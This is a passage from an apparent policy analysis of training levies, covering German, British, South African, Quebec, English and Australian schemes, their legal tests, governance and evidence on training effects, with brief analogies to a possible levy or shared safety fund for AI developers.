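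This rules out poaching as a problem only in the narrow sense. A firm that trains nobody because it can easily hire other firms' graduates is still using training it did not pay for, whether or not the other firms wanted to keep them. Stevens's theory is about this benefit to other employers, which does not depend on the best apprentice leaving on the first day. It includes workers who move after two years, whom the study does not count. The 2011 version also suggests that the threat of poaching may influence firms more than poaching itself. The labour market has become much tighter since 2003. Firms took about one month to fill a skilled job in 2007 and about four in 2022/23.

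The evidence therefore does not fully support the claim that the dual system solved a poaching problem. The system makes skills easier to transfer, which should make poaching easier. Firms train anyway because many apprentices do work that nearly covers the cost of training them, and because firms can keep enough of the others long enough to recover the cost. Neither condition ensures that firms train as many people as would be worthwhile for the whole economy.

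### The levy law of 1976 and the court's test

West Germany came close to a national levy. In the early 1970s firms were offering fewer training places as the number of school leavers grew. In 1974 an expert commission, whose cost model BIBB's surveys still build on, recommended that all employers pay into a central fund. The government adopted a weaker version in the Training Places Promotion Act of 1976, which let it charge employers up to 0.25 per cent of payroll, but only if the places on offer did not exceed the number of applicants by at least 12.5 per cent. The government never used this power.

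The Federal Constitutional Court struck the act down on 10 December 1980 because the Bundesrat, the upper house that represents the state governments, had not consented to it. The act needed that consent because it regulated how public authorities were to administer the scheme. The court found the levy itself constitutional.

German constitutional law is wary of charges of this kind, which it calls special levies. A tax is paid by everybody into the general budget, under rules that divide the money between the federation and the states. A special levy falls on one group and goes into a separate fund, which could let a government get around those rules. The court therefore allowed such levies only on strict conditions:

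- The payers must form a homogeneous group, with shared interests or circumstances that set them apart from the general public.
- The group must have a particular responsibility for the task, because it is closer to the task than taxpayers in general.
- The money must be spent in the interest of the group.

The court found that employers met all the conditions for a special levy. It reasoned that the state leaves practical training to employers under the dual system and may therefore expect them as a group to offer enough places. The spending benefits the group by enlarging the supply of skilled workers, even if a particular employer never receives a grant. The money must not go into the general budget, and the legislature has to check periodically whether a long-running levy is still justified. Any German special levy on AI developers would have to meet the same conditions.

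Parliament replaced the act in 1981 with one that contained no levy. In 2004 the lower house passed a bill for another levy, on firms with more than ten employees whose apprentices made up less than 7 per cent of staff. The Bundesrat resisted the bill, and the government shelved it when business associations promised more training places in a voluntary pact. Since then only states and individual industries have had levies, and the best known is in construction.

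### Bremen's fund

Bremen, the smallest German state, passed its own law in 2023. The bill, published by the state parliament, the Bremische Bürgerschaft (2023), capped the levy at 0.3 per cent of payroll and cited the construction levy as evidence that such schemes can increase training places and share costs fairly. The current terms, as the craft chamber, Handwerkskammer Bremen, explains them, amount to a simple levy-grant scheme:

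net receipt = €2,250 × apprentices − 0.27% × payroll

A firm with a payroll of €5 million owes €13,500, which it recovers in full if it has six apprentices. With four it pays a net €4,500, and with eight it receives a net €4,500. Unlike Quebec's rule, the formula gives the firm the same €2,250 for every additional apprentice. That is only a little over a third of the average net cost of an apprentice in northern Germany, which BIBB puts at €6,198 a year. Firms also receive it for apprentices they would have trained anyway, so much of the spending probably creates no additional training.

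Most of the money goes back to employers. *Ausbildungsunterstützungsfonds* (Bremische Bürgerschaft, 2026), the state government's reply to the opposition, gives figures for the first year. By December 2025 employers had reported levies of €31.7 million and claims to grants of €27.2 million. Because the fund offsets one against the other, it had collected only €7.4 million and paid out €5.2 million. The city of Bremen was among the employers that trained too few people, and the opposition put the city's net bill at about €460,000.

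Lawsuits caused the fund more trouble than its finances did. Employers filed 370 claims against their assessments and later withdrew 19. The pending claims came from 7.4 per cent of the employers that owed money, and they held up €4.9 million because a contested levy is not due until the case ends. The state had to support the fund with €1 million from its budget so that it could pay grants on time. In 2025 the fund had nothing left for its other purpose, paying for career guidance, language support, exam preparation and similar help.

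The courts have mostly sided with the state. Bremen's constitutional court found the law compatible with the state constitution in December 2024, according to the state government (Bremer Senat, 2025). In October 2025 the higher administrative court rejected most of a challenge to the regulation that implements the law (Oberverwaltungsgericht Bremen, 2025). It annulled only a rule that made employers submit their data digitally, because the law had not authorised it. In July 2026 the administrative court dismissed claims against the assessments and declined to refer the law to the Federal Constitutional Court (*Klagen gegen Ausbildungsunterstützungsfonds erfolglos*, 2026). It found the claim by Bremen's chamber of commerce inadmissible. In August the fund's board approved the first support programmes, worth about €4 million, according to a government press release on the education site bildungsklick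 (*Bremen*).

### Berlin's fund

Berlin's parliament passed a different kind of levy on 26 March 2026 (Gesetz- und Verordnungsblatt für Berlin, 2026). Employers with at least ten staff will pay if apprentices make up less than 4.6 per cent of their workforce, which is the national average. The levy resembles a train-or-pay scheme, but it counts apprentices instead of spending. The fund needs to raise at least €75 million a year, but the law leaves the rate to a later regulation.

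Berlin's grants are more selective than Bremen's. Berlin will reimburse an apprentice's pay at the collectively agreed rate, but only for places above both 3.1 per cent of the firm's workforce and the number it had at the end of 2024. This should reduce spending on places that firms would have offered anyway. But a firm that already trained many apprentices in 2024 gets nothing for those places, while one that trained few can claim for most of its new ones.

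A firm could profit from adding an eligible apprentice even if it didn't need another skilled worker. Apprentices' pay averages about €11,600 a year nationally before social contributions, while the average net cost of an apprentice is €8,086. On these figures, the firm would make around €3,500 a year. This gives firms a strong incentive to offer places but a weak one to choose and train apprentices carefully, so much will depend on how well the chambers supervise quality.

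The chambers of industry and commerce opposed Berlin's law. In their position paper *Verordnete Ausbildungsquoten sind keine Lösung* (IHK, 2026), they objected that the city's firms had sharply increased their training contracts in the previous two years and that 40 per cent of firms could not fill all their places. National figures support the second point, with about 35 per cent of training places vacant in 2023, up from 15 per cent in 2010. A levy that makes firms offer more places will achieve little where there are too few applicants. But some young people still cannot find a place, often because they live in the wrong region, want a different occupation or lack the qualifications that firms ask for. Berlin's law allows the fund to spend any surplus on preparing applicants, which may prove to be its more useful task.

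Employers do not have to report their figures until 2027, and the levy and grants start in 2028. The state must review the law in 2029 and every four years after that, in line with the periodic check that the Federal Constitutional Court asked for. The law will lapse once parliament finds that Berlin has had 2,000 more apprenticeships than in 2023 for at least three years in a row.

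## Who runs a sector's training fund?

State parliaments set up the funds in Bremen and Berlin. In some industries, a sectoral training board collects and spends a compulsory levy for that industry. The state makes the levy compulsory, and people from the industry decide how to spend the money. Such a fund needs rules on who sits on the board, who can close the fund, what happens to unspent money and how to keep well-connected firms from taking the grants. Any fund that AI developers might share for safety work would need the same rules.

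### Britain's boards, 1964 to 1989

In the early 1960s, there was concern in Britain about apprenticeships and about finding work for the large post-war generation then leaving school. A Conservative government responded with the Industrial Training Act of 1964, which all parties supported. The Act let ministers create a training board for an industry, with the power to charge a levy and pay grants to firms that trained. Employers, trade unions and educationalists had seats on the boards. *Understanding Training Levies* (Gospel and Casey, 2012) counts 27 boards by 1969, covering 15 million workers, while Stevens counts 28 boards.

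Nobody evaluated the boards with modern statistical methods. Studies from the period suggest that the amount of training increased somewhat and its quality improved more, but the paperwork was a burden, especially for small firms.

Criticism of the boards led the government to review them after 1970. The Employment and Training Act of 1973 then required a vote in Parliament for any levy above 1 per cent of pay and let firms apply for exemption based on their own training. The conditions were loose, and boards rarely refused. In engineering, exempt firms employed 58 per cent of the workforce by 1974/75, and the figure for larger firms reached 85 per cent two years later.

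Exemption moved the system from levy-grant towards train-or-pay, but it also left the funds short of money. Suppose ten firms each pay 100, and the fund pays 1,000 in grants. If the six that train most win exemption, the fund's income falls to 400. That might be enough if the six stopped claiming grants, but Gospel and Casey note that large exempt firms often went on drawing them. The government offered to help finance the boards.

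The Conservative government elected in 1979 wanted to end the system, arguing that individual employers should decide what training to provide and pay for. It abolished most of the boards during the 1980s. Lord Jones, who voted against abolition as a Labour MP, described late-night votes to close "board after board" in a Lords debate (Hansard, *Industrial Training Levy (Construction Industry Training Board) Order 2026*). He traces Britain's skills shortages to those votes. Gospel and Casey found that governments had little evidence to go on when they created, changed or closed the boards.

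By the end of the decade seven boards remained, and the government planned to replace them all with voluntary bodies. Employers in construction and in engineering construction, which builds and maintains power stations, refineries and similar plant, persuaded the government to keep theirs. *2023 Industry Training Board (ITB) review* (Farmer, 2025) quotes the employment secretary's explanation to Parliament in 1989 that workers in these industries moved around a great deal, and many were self-employed, worked for labour-only subcontractors or had short contracts.

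These conditions make the poaching problem unusually severe. Many German firms keep apprentices long enough to recover the cost of training them, but a contractor that needs a bricklayer for six months cannot.

Employers' support did not always produce a levy. Film companies backed a compulsory levy for their industry, and the government created a board for them in 2007, but the board never raised a levy. The government wound it up in 2021, and ScreenSkills, a voluntary body, took over its work.

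### What the construction board charges

The Construction Industry Training Board (CITB) covers England, Scotland and Wales. Its current rates, as CITB's *What you pay and why* sets them out, give this formula:

levy = 0.35% × payroll + 1.25% × payments to taxable subcontractors

Taxable subcontractors are those whose pay the contractor must deduct tax from. A firm that pays £1 million to its own staff owes a levy of £3,500, while one that pays the same amount to taxable subcontractors owes £12,500. One employer complained to Gospel and Casey that such workers "are not our employees" and asked why the firm should pay to train them. The counterargument is that they make up much of the industry's workforce, and somebody has to train them and their successors.

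Small firms pay a reduced levy or none at all, and can still claim grants. A firm with a total wage bill below £150,000 pays nothing, and one with a bill between £150,000 and £499,999 pays half. The government expected about 69 per cent of employers to be exempt and another 15 per cent to pay the reduced rate. In the most recent year for which ministers gave figures, the board paid out nearly £130 million in grants, of which £60 million went to small and micro firms.

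Large firms subsidise small ones through the levy. Some of the larger employers think they could organise training better themselves, and two of the 11 construction employers whom Gospel and Casey interviewed thought the levy poor value. But many large contractors no longer train, while smaller firms take on many of the apprentices. If the large firms later use those workers as subcontractors, the subsidy pays for training that benefits them.

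*Industry Training Board reform* (Department for Work and Pensions, 2026) reports that the levy raised about £228 million in 2024–25. The board earned another £45.6 million from apprenticeship contracts and from selling courses, tests and publications. The engineering construction board (ECITB) raised about £35 million from only 242 firms. It proposes levy rates of 1.2 per cent of pay for site workers and 0.33 per cent for other staff.

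### A vote before each levy

Neither board can charge a levy without an order from Parliament, and each order lasts at most three years. Before each order, the board must show that more than half of the firms likely to pay support the levy, and that these supporters would provide more than half of the money. Together, these conditions prevent a few large companies from imposing a levy on everybody else, and many small firms from imposing one on the companies that would pay most of it.

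The CITB consults 14 employers' federations, which represent their members, and surveys a sample of other employers. Exempt firms have no say in the result, which makes sense because they can receive grants without paying. The table shows the results that Farmer and the government report.

| Vote | Firms in favour | Share of levy value in favour |
|---|---|---|
| CITB 2017 | 76% | 69% |
| CITB 2021 | 66% | 63% |
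| CITB 2025 | 67% | 72% |
| ECITB 2019 | 75% | 87% |
| ECITB 2022 | 85% | 97% |

Two federations, the National Federation of Builders and the Finishes and Interiors Sector, opposed the CITB's plans in 2025, according to The Construction Index. Measuring support through federations may overstate it if a federation's approval counts for members who disagree. In a 2010 survey cited by Gospel and Casey, 65 per cent of levy payers in federations supported the levy, compared with 55 per cent of other payers. Only one employer in ten thought the industry would be better off without the system.

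The vote gives payers a regular chance to end the levy, a chance they did not have under the 2017 apprenticeship levy. It probably also keeps rates down. The board halved its rates for a year during the pandemic, according to CITB's *Previous Levy Rates and Thresholds*. It then restored the earlier rates and has kept them since, although demand for its services has grown by 36 per cent since 2021.

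Employers have only partial control of each board. The responsible minister appoints its members, most of whom must come from industry, and approves its plans. Unions lost their legal right to seats in 1989, but both boards still included union representatives when Gospel and Casey wrote. Only the employer members vote on the levy rate.

### Grants, insiders and reserves

Gospel and Casey's interviews are too few to be representative, but they show how insiders can benefit from a fund without anybody breaking its rules. One employer learned that "a firm down the road had been claiming for years" and put this down to that firm's contacts at the CITB. Three of the 11 employers said they had received no grants, or none recently, and one of these was too busy to apply. Others found the range of grants confusing. A complicated grant scheme favours firms that know it well and have staff to fill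 in the forms.

Two employers also saw a conflict of interest in the CITB's roles. It sets standards, pays grants and runs the National Construction College, so it may have a reason to steer money towards its own courses. Its managers replied that combining these roles extended its reach. The college teaches trades that private providers neglect, such as steeplejacking, and trains people in places where no one else offers courses. Several employers valued having the board find apprentices and deal with the colleges for them.

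Employers can also put pressure on the board by expecting to get back roughly what they paid. Farmer criticised matching each employer's grants to its levy payments, and wanted the board to spend the money where it would help the industry most. This is sensible if the levy is meant to correct underinvestment. But the employers who pay the levy vote on it, and a board that redistributes too much may lose the vote.

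Levy income depends on the industry's wage bill, while grant claims depend on how many people firms decide to train, so the two can diverge quickly. In September 2025 the CITB forecast a deficit of £14 million for the year. In November its trustees heard that cash could fall to about £30 million by the following March, less than two months of levy income, according to CITB's *Board Meeting Minutes* (2025). Mellor's *Building and engineering boards in merger consultation* (2026) reports that the board then cut several grants at short notice and that its chief executive, Tim Balcon, apologised. The winding-up of a pension fund may bring some relief and should pay the board about £20 million, according to Construction Enquirer's *CITB set for £20m pension windfall* (2026).

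The engineering construction board has been more cautious. In 2010 it held reserves of £21.4 million, almost a full year's levy. Payers might reasonably ask why so much of their money was sitting idle. The board said that its industry depends on a few large projects, and that it needed enough to see trainees through if it had to close. The CITB's sudden cuts suggest that this was a good argument for some reserve, though perhaps not such a large one. Farmer recommended that the boards and the government agree on appropriate reserve levels.

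### The Farmer review and the proposed merger

In 2023 the government asked Mark Farmer, who runs a construction consultancy, to review both boards, and it published his report in January 2025. He concluded that firms would still train too little without a compulsory levy and that the levy-grant system should stay. He was much less satisfied with what the boards had achieved. He found that construction labour costs had outpaced national wage growth by 40 per cent over the last economic cycle, while productivity had fallen.

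These figures are weak evidence against the boards, because labour costs and productivity depend on many things besides training, and nobody knows how the industry would have fared without a levy. But the boards could not easily answer him. The CITB mostly measured its performance by counting activities, such as grants paid, which did not show how much training would have happened anyway.

Farmer proposed merging the boards into a single body for planning and developing the workforce. It would spend less on individual employers' applications and more on large programmes that it designed itself, and it would be accountable to both government and industry. He also wanted operating costs cut by at least 5 per cent. The Department for Education, replying in its *2023 Industry Training Board (ITB) review* (2025), accepted 35 of his 63 recommendations outright and 25 in part or in principle. It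 partly accepted the merger, but Patel, in *Demand for industry training board merger rejected*, reported that ministers had no plans to legislate for it.

After a wider review of public bodies, the government returned to the idea and consulted on it from March to June 2026. It would use its existing powers to close one board, and would extend the other to cover both industries, probably in early 2028. Ministers had also considered closer cooperation between separate boards, a new body, and closing both boards. They rejected closing both because they saw no other organisation that could make up for the training that firms would not provide.

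Supporters of merging the CITB and ECITB say a single board would avoid duplication and make it easier for workers to move between related industries. *Industry Training Board reform* (2026), by the industry skills body Energy & Utility Skills, supports the merger because skills shortages increasingly cross industry boundaries. The Federation of Master Builders opposes it (Scottish Construction Now, *Potential CITB and ECITB merger rejected by FMB*). The Chartered Institute of Building doubts that reorganisation will solve old problems and questions how effective the CITB is now (Barnes 2026, *Response to DWP Industry Training Board Reform consultation*).

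A merger would also end engineering construction employers' power to veto their levy. A single board would have a single levy order, and the government would test support across both industries together. On the latest figures, engineering construction firms would make up just over 1 per cent of the payers and pay about 13 per cent of the levy, so it could pass even if they all opposed it. The government points out that the minister would look at how widely support was spread, that the order could set different rates for different activities, and that the board could create committees for each industry, but none of these would replace the veto.

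The government expected to decide in autumn 2026 but does not appear to have announced a decision by early December. Meanwhile, Parliament has renewed both levies, and the new construction order keeps the existing rates for three years.

### Germany's construction fund

In the 1970s, Germany's construction union and two employers' associations made a collective agreement that all their firms would share the cost of apprenticeships through a training fund. SOKA-BAU, the industry's joint welfare fund, collects the levy along with contributions for holiday pay and supplementary pensions, which the industry also pools because building workers change employers so often.

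The levy is about 2 per cent of gross wages, several times the British rate. The fund reimburses a building firm for an apprentice's pay for ten months of the first year, six of the second and one of the third. It adds an allowance for social contributions and helps to pay for courses at shared training centres. Most of the support comes in the first year, when an apprentice costs the firm most, according to BIBB's surveys.

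If an apprentice earns €1,000 a month for three years, the fund repays €17,000 of the €36,000 that the firm pays in wages. A firm with a wage bill of €500,000 contributes €30,000 over the same period, so it recovers its levy by training two apprentices. Small firms have no general exemption, but the repayment for one apprentice covers a larger share of their levy.

A collective agreement normally binds only the firms that belong to the employers' associations. Other firms could avoid the levy and still hire workers whom members had trained, so the union and the associations ask the federal labour ministry to extend the agreement to the whole industry. The ministry needs the consent of a committee with equal numbers from the national employers' and union organisations. The arrangement ends if the union and the employers cancel their agreement or the ministry refuses to extend it.

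Equal representation makes it difficult for either the employers or the union to divert the money without the other's agreement. It gives less protection to firms outside the associations, which have to pay under an agreement they did not negotiate. Britain at least surveys such firms as part of its vote. Some German businesses on the edge of the construction industry have gone to court over whether they count as construction firms, since the fund can claim several years of contributions from them.

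In 2016 the Federal Labour Court ruled that several of the extensions were invalid, partly because the ministry had not shown that the firms already bound by the agreement employed enough of the industry's workers. Parliament passed a law in 2017 that made the agreements binding retroactively, and the Federal Constitutional Court upheld it in 2020. Defenders argued that if the past extensions had lapsed, the fund might have had to repay money it had already spent on holidays, pensions and training.

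### South Africa's sector authorities

South Africa applied the sector model to its whole economy. Employers with a payroll above 500,000 rand a year pay 1 per cent of it to the tax authority, which passes the money to the National Skills Fund and to 21 sector education and training authorities, known as SETAs. Regulations that took effect in 2013 divided each 100 rand as follows.

| Use of the levy | Rand | Before 2013 |
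|---|---|---|
| National Skills Fund | 20 | 20 |
| Mandatory grant to the employer | 20 | 50 |
| Discretionary grants | 49.5 | 20 |
| Administration | 10.5 | 10 |

An employer receives the mandatory grant if it submits a training plan and a report on what it did. The grant does not increase when the firm trains another worker, so it mainly rewards paperwork. The ministry cut the grant to shift money from short courses that firms would have run anyway to full qualifications. Employers objected that the levy was becoming a tax, since they got back only a fifth of it, and that the authorities were already failing to spend the money they had. The national business federation challenged the cut in the Labour Court and won in 2015. The ministry reissued the rule, and the Labour Appeal Court set it aside in 2019.

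A board that awards discretionary grants can avoid some of the deadweight of a fixed formula, but it can also favour its friends. South African auditors have repeatedly reported irregular spending and poorly supervised contracts at some of the country's training authorities. Farmer's proposal to let a British board direct more of its money to large programmes would carry some of the same risk, although the British board must go back to its levy payers for approval.

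Unspent money has been a long-running complaint. The 2013 rules required each authority to spend or commit at least 95 per cent of its discretionary funds by the end of the year and to hand over the rest to the National Skills Fund. The authorities have a reasonable defence, since they pay training providers in stages over several years, and money they have already promised looks idle in their accounts. A strict deadline can also push them into signing poor contracts in the last few weeks. The surplus was no safer in the national fund, where auditors could not verify how several billion rand had been spent in the two years to March 2021.

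Employers and unions have equal numbers of seats on each authority's board, and the minister for higher education appoints the chair. The minister can also replace a failing board with an administrator. These powers protect levy payers if employers and unions share out grants among themselves, but they also let politicians influence the boards. In 2025 the minister, Nobuhle Nkabane, appointed several chairs with links to the governing party, then withdrew the appointments after protests. The president dismissed her in July. Later that year her successor put three of the authorities, including the one for construction, under administration, arguing that their boards could no longer be trusted.

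## Do levies produce more training?

If training rises after a country introduces a levy, some of the rise might have happened anyway. A levy usually covers every large firm at once, so there are no similar firms outside it to compare with. Quebec is the most useful case because it has twice exempted a group of firms from its train-or-pay law while keeping the law for larger ones. Researchers can compare changes in training at the newly exempt firms with changes at firms whose obligations stayed the same.

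### Quebec's exemption of 2004

Quebec applied its law to firms with payrolls above C$1 million in 1996, then lowered the threshold to C$500,000 in 1997 and C$250,000 in 1998. A later government decided that the burden of paperwork on smaller firms outweighed the law's benefits, and in January 2004 it exempted firms with payrolls below C$1 million. The number of covered firms fell from 37,346 to 10,832, although most private-sector employees still worked for a covered firm.

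*Do Train-or-Pay Schemes Really Increase Training Levels?* (Dostie, 2012 working paper, published in a journal in 2015) studies the change using a Statistics Canada survey of about 5,400 workplaces. For every second year from 1999 to 2005, it calculates the share of employees at each workplace who had received classroom training, meaning instruction with a set format and objective, and the share who had received on-the-job training, meaning informal help from a colleague or supervisor. The table gives the averages for medium-sized workplaces, which had payrolls between C$250,000 and C$1 million and were newly exempt in Quebec. Neighbouring Ontario had no such law.

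| Employees trained, medium-sized workplaces | 2003 | 2005 | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quebec, classroom | 34.7% | 23.1% | −11.6 |
| Quebec, on the job | 36.7% | 43.7% | +7.0 |
| Ontario, classroom | 32.8% | 30.2% | −2.6 |
| Ontario, on the job | 42.5% | 39.2% | −3.3 |

The raw changes could reflect something that affected every firm in Quebec, so Dostie subtracted the change at Quebec workplaces that the reform did not affect, which were small ones that had always been exempt and large ones that still had to comply. This method, called difference-in-differences, gave a statistically significant drop of 9.9 percentage points in classroom training and a rise of 3.7 points in on-the-job training, which was too small to distinguish from chance.

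Training at medium-sized firms might also have changed for reasons unrelated to the law, so Dostie then subtracted the same difference in Ontario. The drop in classroom training shrank to 7.1 points, significant only at the 10 per cent level, and the rise in on-the-job training grew to 10.9 points, significant at 5 per cent. He concluded that firms had replaced classroom training with on-the-job training, and that the law had therefore not raised the total.

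The evidence that classroom training fell is stronger than the evidence that other training made up for it. Both comparisons find a fall of similar size, but the large rise in on-the-job training appears only when Ontario is included, and Ontario's figures moved strangely. Between 2003 and 2005, on-the-job training there rose by 5.3 points in small workplaces and 11.3 points in large ones, but fell by 3.3 points in medium-sized ones. The method assumes that Quebec's medium-sized firms would have fallen behind in the same way if the law had stayed in place. If Ontario's dip was a quirk of the sample, so is much of the estimated 10.9-point rise.

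The number of people trained is also a poor measure of the amount of training. An employee who spends an hour learning a machine from a colleague counts as much as one who attends a two-week course. If Quebec firms replaced courses with brief instruction on the job, total training time could have fallen a good deal without showing up in Dostie's figures.

Two other problems probably make his estimates too small. The law applies to firms but the survey samples workplaces, so a small branch of a large company could look exempt when it was not. The government also announced the exemption in June 2003, and some firms may have begun cutting back on training before the last survey under the old rules.

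### The exemption of 2015

In 2015 Quebec raised the threshold again, to C$2 million, and the number of covered employers halved from 17,667 to 8,856. Savard and Blais (2020) evaluated this change for the province's employment ministry in *Rapport d'évaluation*, using compulsory surveys of employers about their training in 2014 and 2018. Of the organisations sampled for 2018, 86 per cent responded.

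The surveys asked about structured training, which must be planned and have an objective but can take place in the firm and be taught by its own staff. This is closer to what the law requires than Dostie's classroom measure is. The share of employers offering any structured training changed as follows.

| Payroll | 2014 | 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| C$250,000–499,999 | 38.7% | 40.9% |
| C$500,000–999,999 | 54.5% | 51.8% |
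| C$1 million–1,999,999 (newly exempt) | 85.4% | 70.7% |
| C$2 million or more | 95.1% | 93.7% |

After allowing for differences such as industry and number of employees, Savard and Blais estimated that the exemption made an employer 14 to 17 percentage points less likely to offer structured training. They then compared firms just above and just below the old and new thresholds, which were more likely to face similar conditions. The estimated fall was 10 to 11.5 points for firms with payrolls between C$1 million and C$1.5 million, and about 14 points for those between C$1.5 million and C$2 million. They also checked for other shocks in payroll bands whose obligations had not changed, and found nothing significant.

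Firms with payrolls between C$750,000 and C$1 million had been exempt since 2004, so the reform did not change their status, yet the share of them offering structured training still fell from 62.8 to 54.6 per cent. Something besides the reform was reducing training among smaller firms, which may be why the estimate for the adjacent payroll band is lower. Having only two survey years makes it hard to tell whether training trends already differed between the groups of firms before 2015.

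The decline was 17 points among exempt firms that had not recently changed their technology or organisation, and 8 points among those that had. It was also steeper in most industries that employ fewer skilled staff. Firms with a pressing need to train mostly kept training, so the law seems to have mattered most where firms saw little reason to train. When newly exempt firms that offered no structured training were asked why, 57 per cent said the law no longer applied to them. Only 11 per cent said competitors recruited the people they trained, the same share as in 2014.

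### Did the law add training or change its form?

Dostie, Dufour and Merrigan (2026), in *Étude rétrospective et prospective de la loi favorisant le développement*, again found that the law makes firms more likely to provide training, and called the effect substantial. This conclusion and Dostie's earlier one mostly concern different questions, although the new one looks like a reversal.

Suppose a firm sends four of its ten employees on a course each year because the law requires it to spend money on training. When it becomes exempt, it cancels the course and has an experienced colleague teach the same four people. Dostie's measures would show classroom training falling by 40 percentage points, on-the-job training rising by 40 and no change in the total. Savard and Blais's measure would show that the firm had stopped training. Savard and Blais acknowledge that firms may have switched to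 informal training and say they did not examine this.

The evidence therefore consistently shows that formal training falls when Quebec removes the obligation, but not whether informal training makes up the loss. The exemptions also affected different firms. The 2004 reform exempted the smallest covered firms, which complied least, so it should have reduced training less than exempting more compliant firms would. Between 2000 and 2003, about 70 per cent of firms with payrolls between C$250,000 and C$500,000 met the requirement, compared with about 87 per cent of those above C$1 million.

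Even if firms only changed the form of their training, the law may have done some good. A course with a certificate can help a worker find another job, while a colleague's instruction is harder to prove to a new employer. Informal teaching may still suit the work better, and it doesn't take people away from production for days. Dostie and colleagues did not try to settle which is better. They could not judge the law's effectiveness because they found no studies of the quality of the training it encourages or of its effect on productivity, and too little information on how firms combine different kinds of training. They also doubted the law's rationale, because they saw no grounds in economic theory to presume that Quebec's firms would train far too little without it.

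Comparisons with other provinces point to a similar change in the kind of training. Gagnon and Smith (2013), in *The Effects of a Training Levy on Training Characteristics and Outcomes*, found much less on-the-job training in Quebec and greater use of outside trainers. They suggest that the law favours training that is easy to document. Courses from accredited providers counted automatically, so employers who bought them did not have to convince an auditor that time with a supervisor counted as training. They cite an observer who wrote in 1998 that the law had created "a veritable training industry".

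Gagnon and Smith also found that on-the-job training was associated with a larger wage increase in Quebec than elsewhere, while formal training was associated with similar increases in both. Firms may have moved most of their training budget to documented courses and kept informal coaching for their most promising employees, who would have earned more anyway. The result therefore doesn't show that the law made informal training more valuable. Quebec also differs from the other provinces in its school system and the strength of its unions, and the survey began three years after the law took effect, so Gagnon and Smith could not compare training before and after.

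*Employee Training in Canada* used surveys from 1994 and 2003, before and after the law. It found that the law had no effect on the share of men who received training from their employers. The share of women who received it rose far more in Quebec than in other provinces, but the increase was too large to be a plausible result of a 1 per cent rule. More women had entered work in the same period, which may account for part of the increase.

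Most of the good evidence comes from firms becoming exempt from the scheme, and it may understate what a levy does when it starts. A firm that has spent eight years hiring trainers and drawing up training plans may keep some of them after its obligation ends, and comparing it with firms still covered would then miss part of the law's original effect.

### England after April 2017

England's levy had much clearer results on paper, and they were bad. The Department for Education reports these numbers of people starting apprenticeships in each academic year (August to July).

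| Academic year | Apprenticeship starts |
|---|---|
| 2015/16 | 509,400 |
| 2016/17 | 494,900 |
| 2017/18 | 375,800 |
| 2018/19 | 393,400 |
| 2020/21 | 321,400 |
| 2024/25 | 353,500 |

The levy began in April 2017, near the end of the 2016/17 academic year. Apprenticeship starts fell by 24 per cent in 2017/18 and have not returned to their earlier level. They were lowest in 2020/21, partly because of the pandemic, and in 2024/25 they were still 29 per cent below the 2016/17 figure.

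The mix of apprenticeships also changed. Intermediate apprenticeships, roughly equivalent to the exams pupils take at 16, fell from more than half of starts in 2016/17 to less than a quarter by 2022/23. Higher apprenticeships, which range from first-year university to master's level, rose from 7 per cent to about a third. The number of apprentices under 19 fell from about 123,000 to 78,000. People aged 25 or over made up 46 per cent of starts before the levy and only slightly more in 2022/23, although critics often say the levy shifted apprenticeships towards older workers. What these older apprentices studied changed more, and many were existing employees who enrolled on management or professional courses.

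The levy account encourages this because it covers fees but not wages. A firm that pays in £35,000 a year could spend it on seven school leavers whose courses cost £5,000 each, but it would also have to pay seven new salaries. Or it could enrol two managers on courses costing £17,500 each. They are already on the payroll, so the firm loses only the time they spend studying. A firm that mainly wants its money back will choose the managers, even if the school leavers would gain more.

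The National Audit Office, which scrutinises public spending, warned in 2019 that some levy payers were replacing their existing professional development, such as graduate schemes, with apprenticeships. It also found that training an apprentice on one of the newer courses cost about £9,000 on average, around double what the government had expected. In January 2026 the government stopped paying for most master's-level apprenticeships for people aged 22 or over, partly to leave more money for young people.

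The fall in starts is much harder to blame on the levy itself, because the government changed the rest of the apprenticeship system at about the same time. From May 2017 employers that paid no levy had to contribute 10 per cent of the fees, though many had previously paid little or nothing in cash. Apprentices had to spend at least a fifth of their working time on training away from their normal duties. New employer-designed courses, with a separate assessment at the end, were replacing the old ones, and colleges and training firms had to apply to a new register. Some employers had also rushed to sign up apprentices before the rules changed, which lowered the numbers just afterwards.

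Small firms felt these changes most. They paid no levy, but they lost nearly free training, and for the first few years the government limited how much training providers could spend on their apprentices. The government cut the 10 per cent contribution to 5 per cent in 2019. Levy payers are about 2 per cent of employers, but by 2022/23 their accounts supported about two thirds of starts. Fees and red tape are a more direct explanation than the levy for the drop among small firms.

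Scottish employers pay the same levy, but Scotland's government kept its own apprenticeship system, without the English accounts and funding rules. Scottish starts rose slightly, from about 26,300 in 2016/17 to 27,100 the following year, which suggests that the English rules caused most of the fall in England. The comparison is imperfect because a Scottish public agency decides how many places to fund, so starts there follow its targets more closely than employers' wishes.

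Comparing English firms just above and below the £3 million allowance, as the Quebec studies did for firms around their threshold, would not help much. An English firm just above the allowance owes almost nothing, unlike a Quebec firm just over the threshold, so it should behave much like a firm that pays no levy. Much larger employers owe substantial amounts, but there are no exempt firms of that size to compare them with.

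Unspent money was the main complaint in the early years. In the first year, levy payers used only about 9 per cent of the money available to them. This figure overstates the problem, because accounts pay for each course in instalments, so a firm that signed up a three-year apprentice in month ten had barely begun to spend. Even so, the department repeatedly underspent its apprenticeship budget, and the Treasury kept the difference.

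Employers who complain about unspent levy money in England tend not to mention that it also pays for apprentices at smaller firms. If every levy payer had spent all its funds, the government would have had to find that money elsewhere, so the scheme depended on some large firms not using their funds for training. As large firms learned to spend their funds and chose more expensive courses, the surplus shrank, and by 2024/25 the budget was overspent. In about seven years, with no change in its rate, the levy went from raising too much for the training that firms wanted to raising too little.

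### Australia's Training Guarantee

Australia's Training Guarantee, which began in July 1990, was a train-or-pay rule like Quebec's, but it was shorter-lived and less successful. Employers with payrolls above A$200,000 had to spend at least 1 per cent of payroll on training, rising to 1.5 per cent in 1992, or pay the shortfall to the tax office.

The requirement was low compared with what employers as a whole already spent on training, which the Australian Bureau of Statistics put at 2.2 per cent of wages in 1989, before the scheme began. A large firm with a training department could comply without doing anything new except the paperwork. The firms below the minimum were often small and had nobody to organise training or keep records.

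Training expenditure rose to 2.6 per cent of wages in 1990 and 2.9 per cent in 1993, then fell to 2.5 per cent in 1996, after the government had suspended the scheme. An effective levy would produce this pattern, but so would firms recording training they had not previously counted, then stopping when they were no longer asked to report it. The levy's true effect could also be larger than the figures suggest, because training might otherwise have fallen during Australia's recession in 1990 and 1991. Without a group of similar firms outside the scheme, the figures cannot separate these possibilities.

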